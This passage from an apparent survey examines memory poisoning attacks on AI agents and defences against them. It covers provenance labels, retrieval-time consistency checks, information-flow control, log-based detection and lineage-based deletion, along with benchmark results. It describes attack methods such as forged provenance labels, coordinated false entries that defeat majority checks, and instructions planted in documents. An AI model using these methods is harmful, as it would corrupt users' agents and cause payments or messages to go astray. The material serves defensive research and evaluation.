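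Public registers don't give a reliable count of attacks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor of AI incidents, which includes summaries written by AI. Its entry on Microsoft's findings, OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), gives the number of companies involved as over 50, but Microsoft counted 31 companies and about 50 prompts. The monitor also lists Rehberger's Gemini demonstration, in OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), although the only account affected was his own. Counting entries would therefore overstate the number of attacks by including demonstrations, while missing every attack that nobody noticed.

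### What would make an estimate possible

The share of users whose assistant acts on a poisoned memory in a given year depends on three probabilities:

P(affected) = P(user meets hostile text) × P(assistant stores it) × P(assistant later acts on it)

As in the HalfLife estimate for planted comments, each step's rate applies only to the cases that passed the step before. Laboratory tests give rough rates for the last two steps, for the attacks that researchers chose to test. The rate for the first step, meeting hostile text, is unknown and could change the result greatly. If the last two rates are each 50%, and one user in 1,000 meets hostile text in a year, 250 users in every million are affected, compared with two or three if only one in 100,000 meets it.

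Companies that run assistants could measure the effect of memory attacks directly by taking a random sample of users' memories, with suitable privacy protection, and tracing each entry to the message, page or file it came from. To make this possible, the software must record the source of each entry. The companies would need to publish how many users they checked, how many had entries planted by outsiders, and how many of those entries had influenced a later answer or action.

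If a check of 10,000 randomly chosen users found no poisoned entries, up to about 0.03% of all users could still have them, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a service with 100 million users, that is 30,000 people. The check would also miss false facts that look like real ones. The company could estimate how many it missed by planting harmless false entries in test accounts and seeing what share its reviewers found.

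When security companies report a case, they could state how many computers they monitored and for how long. A useful report would also include the dates when the text was planted and took effect, how investigators found it, and whether the agent stored it, retrieved it or acted on it. Registers could then list demonstrations, attempts and confirmed losses separately. They can already use a common label, because ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes memory poisoning as a technique.

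## Protecting and repairing agent memory

Developers can stop a false memory when the agent saves it, when the software retrieves it, or when the agent is about to act on it. If it gets past all these checks, someone has to remove it without destroying the rest of the agent's memory.

### Checking entries before the agent saves them

The most direct check is on the source of each memory. An assistant can store only its user's own messages, which stopped most Trojan Hippo attacks but also kept the assistant from remembering its own advice.

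People can also approve entries. Lin and colleagues describe VerificAgent, a 2025 system in which people audit proposed memories before the agent receives a fixed, approved set. Such review is practical for an agent with a short list of lasting rules, but few people would read every note a personal assistant takes. Reviewers can still approve a plausible falsehood. Someone who sees a note about a supplier's new bank details can't tell whether it is true without asking the supplier.

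A less drastic option is to keep doubtful text with a provenance label that records its source and date. The agent could then use a claim from a web page to answer a question but not to make a payment.

Summarising can remove the details that such a label is meant to preserve. In an example from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an attacker places a payment instruction in a PDF, valid only until June 30. The agent saves the payment details without the date, and in July it pays an obsolete account. Agents can also make a doubtful claim look certain when they save it. Once the label is gone, the wording may give no sign of a problem. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a model's summary of poisoned text is a genuine summary, so a filter that reads only the content can't tell it from a harmless one.

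Attackers can also forge a label if the software accepts an entry's own label without checking it. In the FARMA attack, Karamchandani and colleagues marked their false records as the agent's own verified work, and the provenance check in their SENTINEL defence let them through. MemLineage uses cryptographic signatures to make labels harder to forge, and tracks which earlier entries each new one came from. The agent checks this history before sensitive actions. But if the software doesn't recognise that a poisoned entry influenced a later one, the later entry looks clean.

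Lin and colleagues describe another design, TMA-NM, in which only an explicit endorsement can give an entry more authority than its original source had. Rewording the entry or passing it through a trusted tool does not raise its authority. The software still has to identify the original source correctly. Strict rules about sources also limit the use of true and useful information, which often comes from sources that the software has no reason to trust.

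### Comparing what several memories imply

A-MemGuard checks memories when the agent retrieves them. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, designed it for entries that look reasonable alone but cause harm in a particular situation. A note to prioritise urgent-looking emails sounds sensible, for example, until one of those emails is a scam. The defence works in four steps:

1. The software retrieves several memories related to the request, four in the main experiments.
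2. For each memory separately, the model explains how that memory bears on the request. The software reduces the explanation to a chain of entities and relations.
3. It scores how far each chain differs from the group, and discards any memory whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. It stores the rejected chain as a "lesson". If a later plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to reconsider the plan.

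Wei and colleagues report that the A-MemGuard defence cuts attack success by over 95%, but in their tests against the AgentPoison attack, only the retrieval step on a hospital-records agent showed a reduction that large. Without a defence, the attack always succeeded on that agent. With A-MemGuard, poisoned memories got through the retrieval step in at most 2% of tests, yet the full attack still succeeded in 6–36%, depending on the model and search method. On a question-answering agent, the full attack's success rate fell from 28–54% to 18–43%.

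The defence also made the hospital agent less accurate on ordinary requests in three of four setups, by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. Retrieving more memories made the defence more effective. In one setup, the full attack succeeded 42% of the time when the software compared two memories and 4% when it compared eight.

All of this assumes that most of the retrieved memories are genuine. Suppose the software retrieves five memories, and three are forged to make the same false claim. The two genuine memories are then the outliers, so A-MemGuard may discard them and store their correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid. FARMA exploits this weakness, which RobustRAG's voting on retrieved passages also has.

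The comparison is also impossible when the software retrieves only one relevant memory. *MemForm* (2026), which tested an adapted version of A-MemGuard, had to skip the check in those cases.

In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das propose using metadata to find coordinated entries, because an attacker who controls a few accounts may leave a pattern there even when the text looks normal. This should make forged entries that agree with each other less useful to the attacker, if the attacker can't also forge the metadata.

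### Keeping untrusted text away from sensitive tool calls

Information-flow control limits what a false statement can cause, even if the model treats it as true. The software tracks where each piece of data came from and applies rules outside the model to determine whether that data may influence an action.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains CaMeL, a 2025 design that uses two language models. One reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other extracts information from untrusted text but can't use tools. A separate program, the interpreter, runs the plan and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

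Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice, and the account number comes from a web page. The page can't add a payment to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. But the page could still supply a false account number for the requested payment, so the policy has to refuse account numbers from untrusted sources.

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also labels data. When a result is less trustworthy than what the planning model has already seen, FIDES can store it in a variable, which the model can refer to without reading the result. But someone has to assign the labels. AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks and prompt injections used to test FIDES, did not include labels, so the researchers had to infer them.

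According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and completed ordinary tasks about as well as an unprotected agent. But it needs more preparation, because it writes the code to process a tool's output before seeing that output, and so must know the exact format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the standard tool descriptions in two test collections lacked this information, and that CaMeL agents were not reasonably useful without it. The paper describes adding it as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

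Legitimate tasks are harder to protect when the next action depends on outside text. If a user says "do what my manager asked in that email", the assistant can't plan the work without reading the email. Under a strict policy, the assistant has to refuse such requests or ask the user to approve each step. The simpler blocking rule tested against Trojan Hippo also made the assistant much less useful.

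These controls protect against poisoned memories only if the labels last between sessions. If an agent saves the web page's account number without its label, the next session may treat it as trusted. Lin and colleagues describe PerMIT, which passes outside values through a restricted memory interface and requires confirmation of the exact value for a particular tool. A user might approve one account number for payments without approving everything else on the page. But controls on tool calls don't stop an assistant from repeating a false memory in its answers.

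Proof-of-Execution Memory, which Lin and colleagues also describe, specifically addresses forged records of completed checks. The trusted software that runs the tools writes a receipt for each check, and the agent consults that receipt instead of its own notes before skipping a check.

### What a log of tool calls can reveal

Companies may also try to detect attacks by monitoring what their agents do. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, June 2026) examined detectors that have access only to a log of the agent's tool calls, not to the contents of its memory or messages.

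If a planted email address exists only in memory, and the agent can read memory only through a tool, the agent has to call that tool before it can send anything to the address. Leong found this sequence in all 289 successful attacks that met these conditions. The attacks covered 87 test configurations, but no single experiment included enough configurations to rule out an exception rate of 10%.

The sequence does not appear in the log when the software loads memories automatically. In one version of the MINJA attack, it appeared in all 80 successful attacks where the agent had to look up the planted record, and in none of the 141 where the software supplied it. Automatic loading is common, so a detector that relies on the sequence would miss many attacks. It might still flag something else, such as an unusual recipient.

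Harmless sessions often produce the same sequence, because agents also look up addresses in memory for ordinary emails. Across 13 models, between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions matched it. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at least 96% of alarms would be false.

An earlier version of the paper recommended filtering by the sequence first, then checking the recipient. Leong has withdrawn that recommendation and now says the sequence is not a usable detector. In one test, the recipient check flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and combining the two checks still flagged 45%.

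Leong also withdrew the explanation that agents chose not to retrieve the planted address when a copy was already in their context. Those agents rarely retrieved it because their memory stores didn't contain it. In a new experiment, the agent always had a copy in its context, and it retrieved the address from memory in all 108 trials where the store contained it and in none of the 108 where it didn't.

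The practical remedy is to log each automatic retrieval as a separate event, which existing monitoring standards already allow. These logs would help investigators see which memory entries were in the model's context before a harmful action, but investigators would still have to work out which entry was false.

### Deleting an entry, its descendants or everything since a certain date

The simplest repair is to delete the false entry, which works if the agent has never used it to write anything else. If the agent has copied the claim into a summary or a user profile, those copies remain. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, faulty skills similarly remained after the skills they came from were gone. An active plan can also contain the claim after the entry is deleted.

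Deleting everything derived from the entry removes these copies, but it requires a record of what the agent read each time it wrote something. It can also remove good memories that the agent wrote while the false entry was in its context.

Restoring a snapshot returns the whole memory to an earlier state, so defenders don't need to find every copy of the poison. They do need to know when it arrived, and the agent loses everything useful it has learned since the snapshot. Restoring can also bring back information that the user has since deleted. None of these repairs can undo actions the agent has already taken, such as making a payment or sending an email.

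### Repairs that lose good memories

Chen and colleagues' MemSecBench tests whether agents can clean up after a successful attack. It has 310 cases, which the researchers ran on every combination of two agents, four memory systems and three models. After the agent had stored something malicious, the researchers asked it to clean up its memory without telling it which entry was bad. A repair counted as successful only if the malicious content was gone or neutralised and every required good memory remained.

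On average, the agents dealt with the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, kept all the required good memories in 62.5%, and did both in only 56.1%. A test that checked only whether the poison was gone would have greatly overstated how well the repairs worked. The table shows the average rate of complete repair across the three models.

| Memory system | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own memory | 68.0% | 45.2% |
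| Mem0 | 62.1% | 51.3% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 60.4% | 40.8% |
| A-MEM | 90.1% | 31.4% |

A-MEM had the best results on OpenClaw and the worst on Hermes, so a company can't judge a memory system's safety without testing it with the agent that will use it. These averages are approximate, because each combination of agent and memory system ran each case once and a language model judged the results. That model agreed with two human reviewers on about 91% of a sample.

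### How far one deletion reaches

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) measures how much good memory an agent loses when it deletes everything derived from a source. The paper's system, LinEra, protects privacy after a user asks an agent to forget something, but the same method could remove memories derived from a poisoned message.

LinEra records everything the model could see when it wrote a memory as that memory's parents. It then encrypts the memory with a key that depends on the parents' keys:

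k_m = H(k₁, k₂, …, k_n, r_m)

Here k₁ to k_n are the parents' keys, r_m is a secret value for the new memory, and H is a function that combines them and can't practically be reversed. Destroying one message's secret makes it impossible to compute that message's key or the key of any memory derived from it. The software doesn't have to find those memories, and backup copies become unreadable too.

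The cost depends on how many original messages, or turns, lie behind each memory. If a random share p of turns is forgotten, a memory that depends on f turns survives with probability

P(survives) ≈ (1 − p)^f

When p is 1%, a memory that depends on four turns has a 96% chance of surviving, but one that depends on 180 turns has a 16% chance.

Ameur and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to compare two ways of writing memories from ten long conversations. In one, the model summarised each session and was also given a few earlier memories, which had parents of their own. In the other, it extracted facts from four turns at a time, with no other input. The answer score measures how closely the agent's answers matched the wording of the correct answers, on questions whose evidence had not been deleted.

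| | Whole-session summaries | Four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns behind each memory | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Derived memories erased after forgetting 1% of turns | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Derived memories erased after forgetting 10% of turns | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before forgetting | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after forgetting 1% | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Answer score after rewriting the lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

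Forgetting 1% of turns therefore roughly halved the answer score with whole-session summaries but barely changed it with short windows. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored the score in both cases. This required 169 new summaries for whole sessions and 57 short extractions for short windows.

Short windows look clearly better here, though they might work less well when a fact makes sense only given a much earlier conversation. Existing products may also need changes. The memory software mem0 normally shows its model the last ten messages, and in one test with 60 messages, forgetting the sensitive messages left only 3 of 130 memories.

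An attacker may need only one poisoned message. In tests with a smaller model, forgetting a single turn erased an average of 58 of the about 190 derived memories per conversation.

The system would lose fewer memories if it guessed which sources actually influenced each one. Ameur and colleagues tried recording only the three most similar items as a memory's parents, but after the agent had supposedly forgotten 71 planted secrets, memories derived from 13 of them still revealed what the secret was about. An attacker who had all the files and current keys recovered nothing when LinEra kept its full record, but recovered information about 70 of the 71 secrets after ordinary deletion.

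LinEra can't identify the poisoned message. It also can't remove the same false claim if another source supplied it separately, or track text the model read outside the monitored software.

### Five requirements for a memory system

Lin and colleagues propose five requirements that a secure memory system should meet, with a way to test each one.

| Requirement | In plain words | What to measure |
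|---|---|---|
| Write authorization | Every entry has a verified source that was allowed to write it | How many attacks get in, and how many genuine entries the system rejects |
| Provenance visibility | An auditor can trace each entry to its origin, even through summaries and merges | The share of entries that can be traced |
| Principal-scoped retrieval | A search returns only what the person or agent asking may see | How often it returns someone else's entries |
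| Rollbackability | The operator can restore an earlier state without bringing back deleted data or cancelled permissions | How accurate, complete and fast the restoration is |
| Verified forgetting | After a deletion, attempts to recover the content succeed no more often than a limit set in advance | The success rate of a stated set of attempts |

An empty memory could never leak or mislead, so Lin and colleagues also require the agent to do useful work that it couldn't do without its memory. A memory that meets all five requirements can still contain false entries, because an authorised source can be wrong.

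Researchers have tested some of these requirements together. LinEra combines tracing with forgetting. GateMem, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues describe, checks who can see an entry and what the agent reveals after deleting it. MAPLE-Guard checks entries when an agent writes them and again when they pass into memory shared with other agents. MemSecBench covers the attack, its later effect and the repair, but it tests the last two on separate copies of the poisoned memory, so it doesn't show how an agent behaves after the repair.

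Lin and colleagues report no test of all five requirements in one system. Restoring a snapshot can undo earlier deletions, so they propose deleting an entry, restoring an older snapshot, and checking whether the entry comes back. They also propose following repaired agents through later updates to see whether the same faults return. To test a poisoned agent this way, researchers would have to let it read new material after the repair, as well as the page that originally poisoned it.

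## How benchmarks measure these attacks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and rules for testing many attacks, defences or models in the same way. Most of the success rates in earlier sections come from papers that set their own rules, so they can't be ranked against each other. An attack with a reported success rate of 90% may be less dangerous than one with a rate of 40%, if the first attack needs more access or its rate leaves out trials that failed early.

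Fendley and colleagues found few standard metrics across tasks in the research on poisoning language models. Even the word "stealthy" can mean that poison is hard to detect or just that there is little of it. Two tests need to match on at least these points before anyone can compare their success rates:

| What has to match | How much it can matter |
|---|---|
| The attacker's access | AgentPoison succeeded 72% of the time when the memory system stored its text unchanged and 2% when Mem0 rewrote it |
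| What counts as success | In MPBench, storing the poison is enough, even if the agent never uses it |
| The number of tries | Hu and colleagues' rare trigger worked in 1.8% of single tries, but at least once in 32 tries for 10.5% of prompts |
| The rate without poison | Hillel and colleagues' model already chose false financial news 34% of the time before the attack raised this to 80.7% |
| Usefulness on ordinary tasks | Blocking an assistant from sending anything stopped Trojan Hippo, but also stopped the assistant from answering email |

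The number of trials matters too. If an attack's true success rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured in N independent trials is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

If an attack's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 16 percentage points with 10 trials and 5 points with 100. Two attacks that succeed in four and seven of ten trials may therefore be equally effective.

### Image attacks under ordinary training conditions

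In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues showed that the results of early image attacks depended strongly on the test conditions. They recreated four attacks in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials for each setting.

The attack from *Poison Frogs!* worked 92% of the time at first. Its success rate fell to 51% when training included randomly flipped and cropped images, which is standard practice, and to 7% when the researchers mirrored the target photograph. Training with flipped and cropped images also reduced another attack's success rate from 88% to 19%. For the attack from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, the rate fell from 69% to as low as 18% on a more widely used type of network.

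Schwarzschild and colleagues also kept the poison rate at 1% while changing the size of the dataset. Success rates changed, but in no consistent direction, so reporting the percentage of poisoned images was not enough to make two experiments comparable.

They then built a benchmark with random targets and the same limit on how much each attack could change an image. When they trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, five of six attacks succeeded in less than 3% of trials. The sixth, Witches' Brew, succeeded in 26%. On a second dataset, an attack called Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and Witches' Brew in 32%. When the victim retrained only the last layer of a network on CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials if the attacker knew the network, but in 8.5% if the attacker had not seen it.

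These results are evidence that many early attacks were fragile, but not that poisoning is fragile in general. They also predate the 250-document experiments on language models.

### Federated learning and the share of hostile devices

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own private data. They send the resulting weight changes to a server, which averages them into a shared model. An attacker who controls some devices can train their copies on bad data or manipulate the weight changes directly.

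Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, objected that leading attack papers assumed the attacker controlled up to 25% of the devices. For Google's phone keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would be 250 million phones. They tested much smaller shares of attacker-controlled devices on three datasets. The table shows the shared model's accuracy when the server simply averaged the updates.

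| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of devices train on bad data | 0.01% of devices manipulate their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call even simple averaging highly robust. That fits the results for bad data, but a ten-point loss of accuracy from one device in 10,000 is substantial. Their case is stronger for servers that use existing defences, where attacks from 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Simply limiting the size of each update protected the model about as well as more complicated methods.

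These tests measured only damage to overall accuracy. A backdoor can leave accuracy almost unchanged, so the results don't show that the tested defences would stop one.

### Benchmarks for backdoors and preference data

Later benchmarks included more attacks and defences in a single codebase. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) implemented 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences. Using four models, four datasets and five poison rates, they ran 11,492 of the 51,200 possible combinations.

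Wu and colleagues argue that researchers often test a new method against too few earlier ones, and that an attack or defence built on one assumption soon fails when someone designs a method to break it. Their own selection of methods is biased because they left out those that were hard to reproduce, which can include attacks that work well for their designers.

*BackdoorLLM* (2024) extended this approach to language models, covering attacks that poison data, edit weights, change a model's internal activity, or target its step-by-step reasoning. According to Reese and colleagues' *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the benchmark showed that backdoors were generally feasible and effective, and suggested that larger models may be more vulnerable to some of them. The finding about size may not apply to every planted behaviour, given the conflicting results on model size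 after post-training.

*PoisonBench* (2024) covers preference training and varies the model's size, the training method, the amount of poison and the trigger. Its main result is a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and the attack's effect, which a success rate measured at only one poison rate could not show.

### MemoryDojo

*MemoryDojo*, a benchmark from November 2026, compares five memory systems under the same attack. Each of its 155 trajectories is a sequence of sessions. The agent keeps its memory between sessions but starts each one with a fresh context window. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In 93 trajectories, each trajectory takes all its tasks from one of these areas. Another 31 mix the areas, and the last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after filling the memory with an average of 48 earlier conversations. The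 longest trajectory has 60 tasks.

The attacker's only action is to add text to one tool result, usually in the first session. The goal depends on the area and might be a $10 transfer or a recommendation for a certain hotel. When the researchers calculate the poison's later effect, they exclude the session in which it arrives.

Their results for Mem0, with GPT-5.6-Luna and poison that had not been optimised, show how the measures fit together. Some version of the poison reached memory in 60.75% of runs. Mem0 retrieved poison in 56.70% of all later tasks, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in 13.93% of those:

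0.5670 × 0.1393 = 0.0790

The attack therefore succeeded in 7.90% of later tasks. Out of 1,000 such tasks, Mem0 would retrieve poison in 567 and the agent would act on it in 79. This calculation leaves out the 60.75% because the retrieval rate already includes the runs in which Mem0 stored no poison. The researchers also report that in 14.52% of runs, the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once. That figure is higher because a run counts after a single success.

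The next table shows the share of later tasks in which the attack succeeded. For the optimised poison, a second model revised the attack text using a description of the memory system and feedback from separate practice tasks. The last two columns appear to use optimised poison too.

| Memory system | One area, original poison | One area, optimised poison | Mixed areas | Mixed areas after a long history |
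|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Optimisation moved Letta from third most vulnerable to first. Letta retrieved the poison only slightly more often (72% of later tasks, up from 65%), but the agent acted on it in 64% of those tasks instead of 24%. The optimised poison also spread further within memory. Agents sometimes wrote new poisoned entries during later tasks, and the share of poisoned retrievals that included such entries rose by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the system.

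The last two columns use the same tasks, so comparing them shows the effect of the long history. The history reduced the attack's success on every system and moved Letta from most vulnerable to least. Letta always loads a small core memory, and the researchers suggest that the earlier conversations influenced what it kept there. Letta retrieved poison in 55.7% of later tasks without the history and 7.9% with it. Planting the poison halfway through a sequence had a similar effect, cutting the success rate on Letta from 46.3% to 6.7% in the one-area test.

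Letta's 0% attack success rate comes from 124 runs. Even if those runs were independent, the attack could still succeed in about 2% of similar runs.

The ranking of memory systems also depended on the model. With the same optimised poison, GPT-5.4-mini did what the attacker wanted in 48.7% of later tasks on Memora but 4.9% on Letta. Graphiti had the lowest attack success rate with all four models tested. It stores whole sessions but returns short facts about how things are related, which often leave out the attacker's instruction.

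The researchers compared complete systems using each one's own retrieval method, with limits that ranged from five notes for A-MEM to 20 results for Mem0. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of how each system stores information, and they don't show that a graph is always the safest way to store memories.

### Success after retrieval and success overall

Dividing the overall success rate in *InjecMEM*, 35.6%, by the 76.6% success rate after retrieval gives the retrieval rate:

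0.356 / 0.766 = 0.465

The software therefore retrieved the planted record in about 46% of trials. With MemGPT, a second memory system, it retrieved the record in 37.2% of trials. The attack worked in 48.6% of those, or 18.1% of all MemGPT trials.

The retrieval rate also depends on how many questions the test asks. In one set of results, the software retrieved the planted record for 61.4% of the first questions about its subject, but for only 35.4% of the first 50. Testing each attack with a single question would have made the attack look much more reliable.

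All of these figures apply to attackers who can see the model's weights. An attack text optimised for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 never worked on the 3- or 14-billion-parameter versions. When the researchers optimised a text for two sizes at once, it worked on the 14-billion-parameter version in 64.2% of the cases where the software retrieved it.

### The MemPoison benchmark and AgentLAB

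*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark unrelated to Wang and colleagues' attack of the same name. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers memory poisoning as one of five attacks that unfold over many steps.

| | MemPoison benchmark | AgentLAB |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 1,227, all on memory poisoning | 644 across five kinds of attack |
| How the poison arrives | A user's message, a tool result or a message from another agent | Content such as emails, code comments and documents |
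| What counts as success | The answer matches the attacker's target | The agent carries out a risky request that it would normally refuse |
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and seven open models | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 |
| Memory attack success without a defence | 54.7% to 66.9%, depending on the model | 34.6% to 67.3%, depending on the model |
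| Success with the most effective defence overall | 10.7% on average, with several defences combined | 8.1% to 56.8%, when the software repeats the user's request at each step |

The similarity between the two ranges means little because the benchmarks define success so differently. An agent that remembers a false web address would count as a failure in the first benchmark, but not necessarily in the second.

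Gao and colleagues divide their cases into three levels. At the first, one record contains the whole falsehood. At the second, the attacker spreads it over several records that look harmless alone. At the third, a record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as preparing a monthly report. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on average 45.4%, 51.7% and 76.7% of the time. A consistency check before storage cut these rates to 4.8%, 22.5% and 27.8%. A benchmark with only first-level attacks would have made the check look much more effective than it was.

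The researchers ran each case with and without poison. Models answered correctly in 94.4% of clean runs, so poor ability explains little of the attack's success. When the researchers removed the planted records from the retrieved text and reran the request, between 89% and 96% of the poisoned answers became correct, depending on the level. This is strong evidence that those records caused the errors.

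One standard defence, a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, lowered the attack's success rate only from 62.6% to 58.6%. The clean runs showed that it also cut accuracy on clean tasks from 94.4% to 61.3%.

In AgentLAB, Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt to inject a task through tool results, but memory poisoning worked on it 38.8% of the time, so a good result against prompt injection doesn't guarantee safe memory. One of the paper's summary figures seems to be wrong. Jiang and colleagues give GPT-5.1 an overall attack success rate of 69.9%, but its five separate rates average 60.2%. For the other five models, the overall figure is the simple average of the separate rates.

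### What the benchmarks have not tested

None of these results covers the leading models of late 2026. The newest model in the memory benchmarks is GPT-5.6-Luna, and the newest from Google and Anthropic are Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In the MemPoison benchmark, GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate of the ten models and the older GPT-4o had the lowest, so it isn't safe to assume that newer models resist these attacks better.

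The benchmarks also provide little evidence about attackers who adapt to a defence. MemoryDojo adapts its poison to each memory system but tests no defences. MemPoison uses fixed cases, so its 10.7% attack success rate against combined defences applies to attacks that nobody had revised to evade them. AgentLAB's attacker revises its text to satisfy a separate judge model, not to evade a defence. A stronger test would give the attacker a copy of the defence and a stated number of attempts to beat it, then measure success on new tasks.

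The benchmarks also don't test long-term use. Someone who gives an assistant ten tasks a day would finish MemoryDojo's longest sequence in six days. MemoryDojo places its long history before the poison, so it tests whether an attack can enter a full memory, not whether the poison still works after months of new entries. In the mixed sequences, attacks on four of the five systems became less successful as more tasks passed, while the success rate on Letta stayed near 15%. A test covering months of use would also need to include software updates, model changes and users who edit their own memories.

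No benchmark described here combines poisoned training with poisoned memory. The combination could matter because many backdoors need a trigger at the time of use, and a stored note could supply one in session after session. Researchers could test this by running the same tasks with a clean and a backdoored model, each with clean and poisoned memory. The extra effect of combining the attacks would be

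extra effect = both − model only − memory only + neither

where each term is an attack success rate. If the rates were 60% with both, 5% with only the backdoored model, 10% with only the poisoned memory and 0% with neither, the combination would add 45 percentage points that separate benchmarks would miss.
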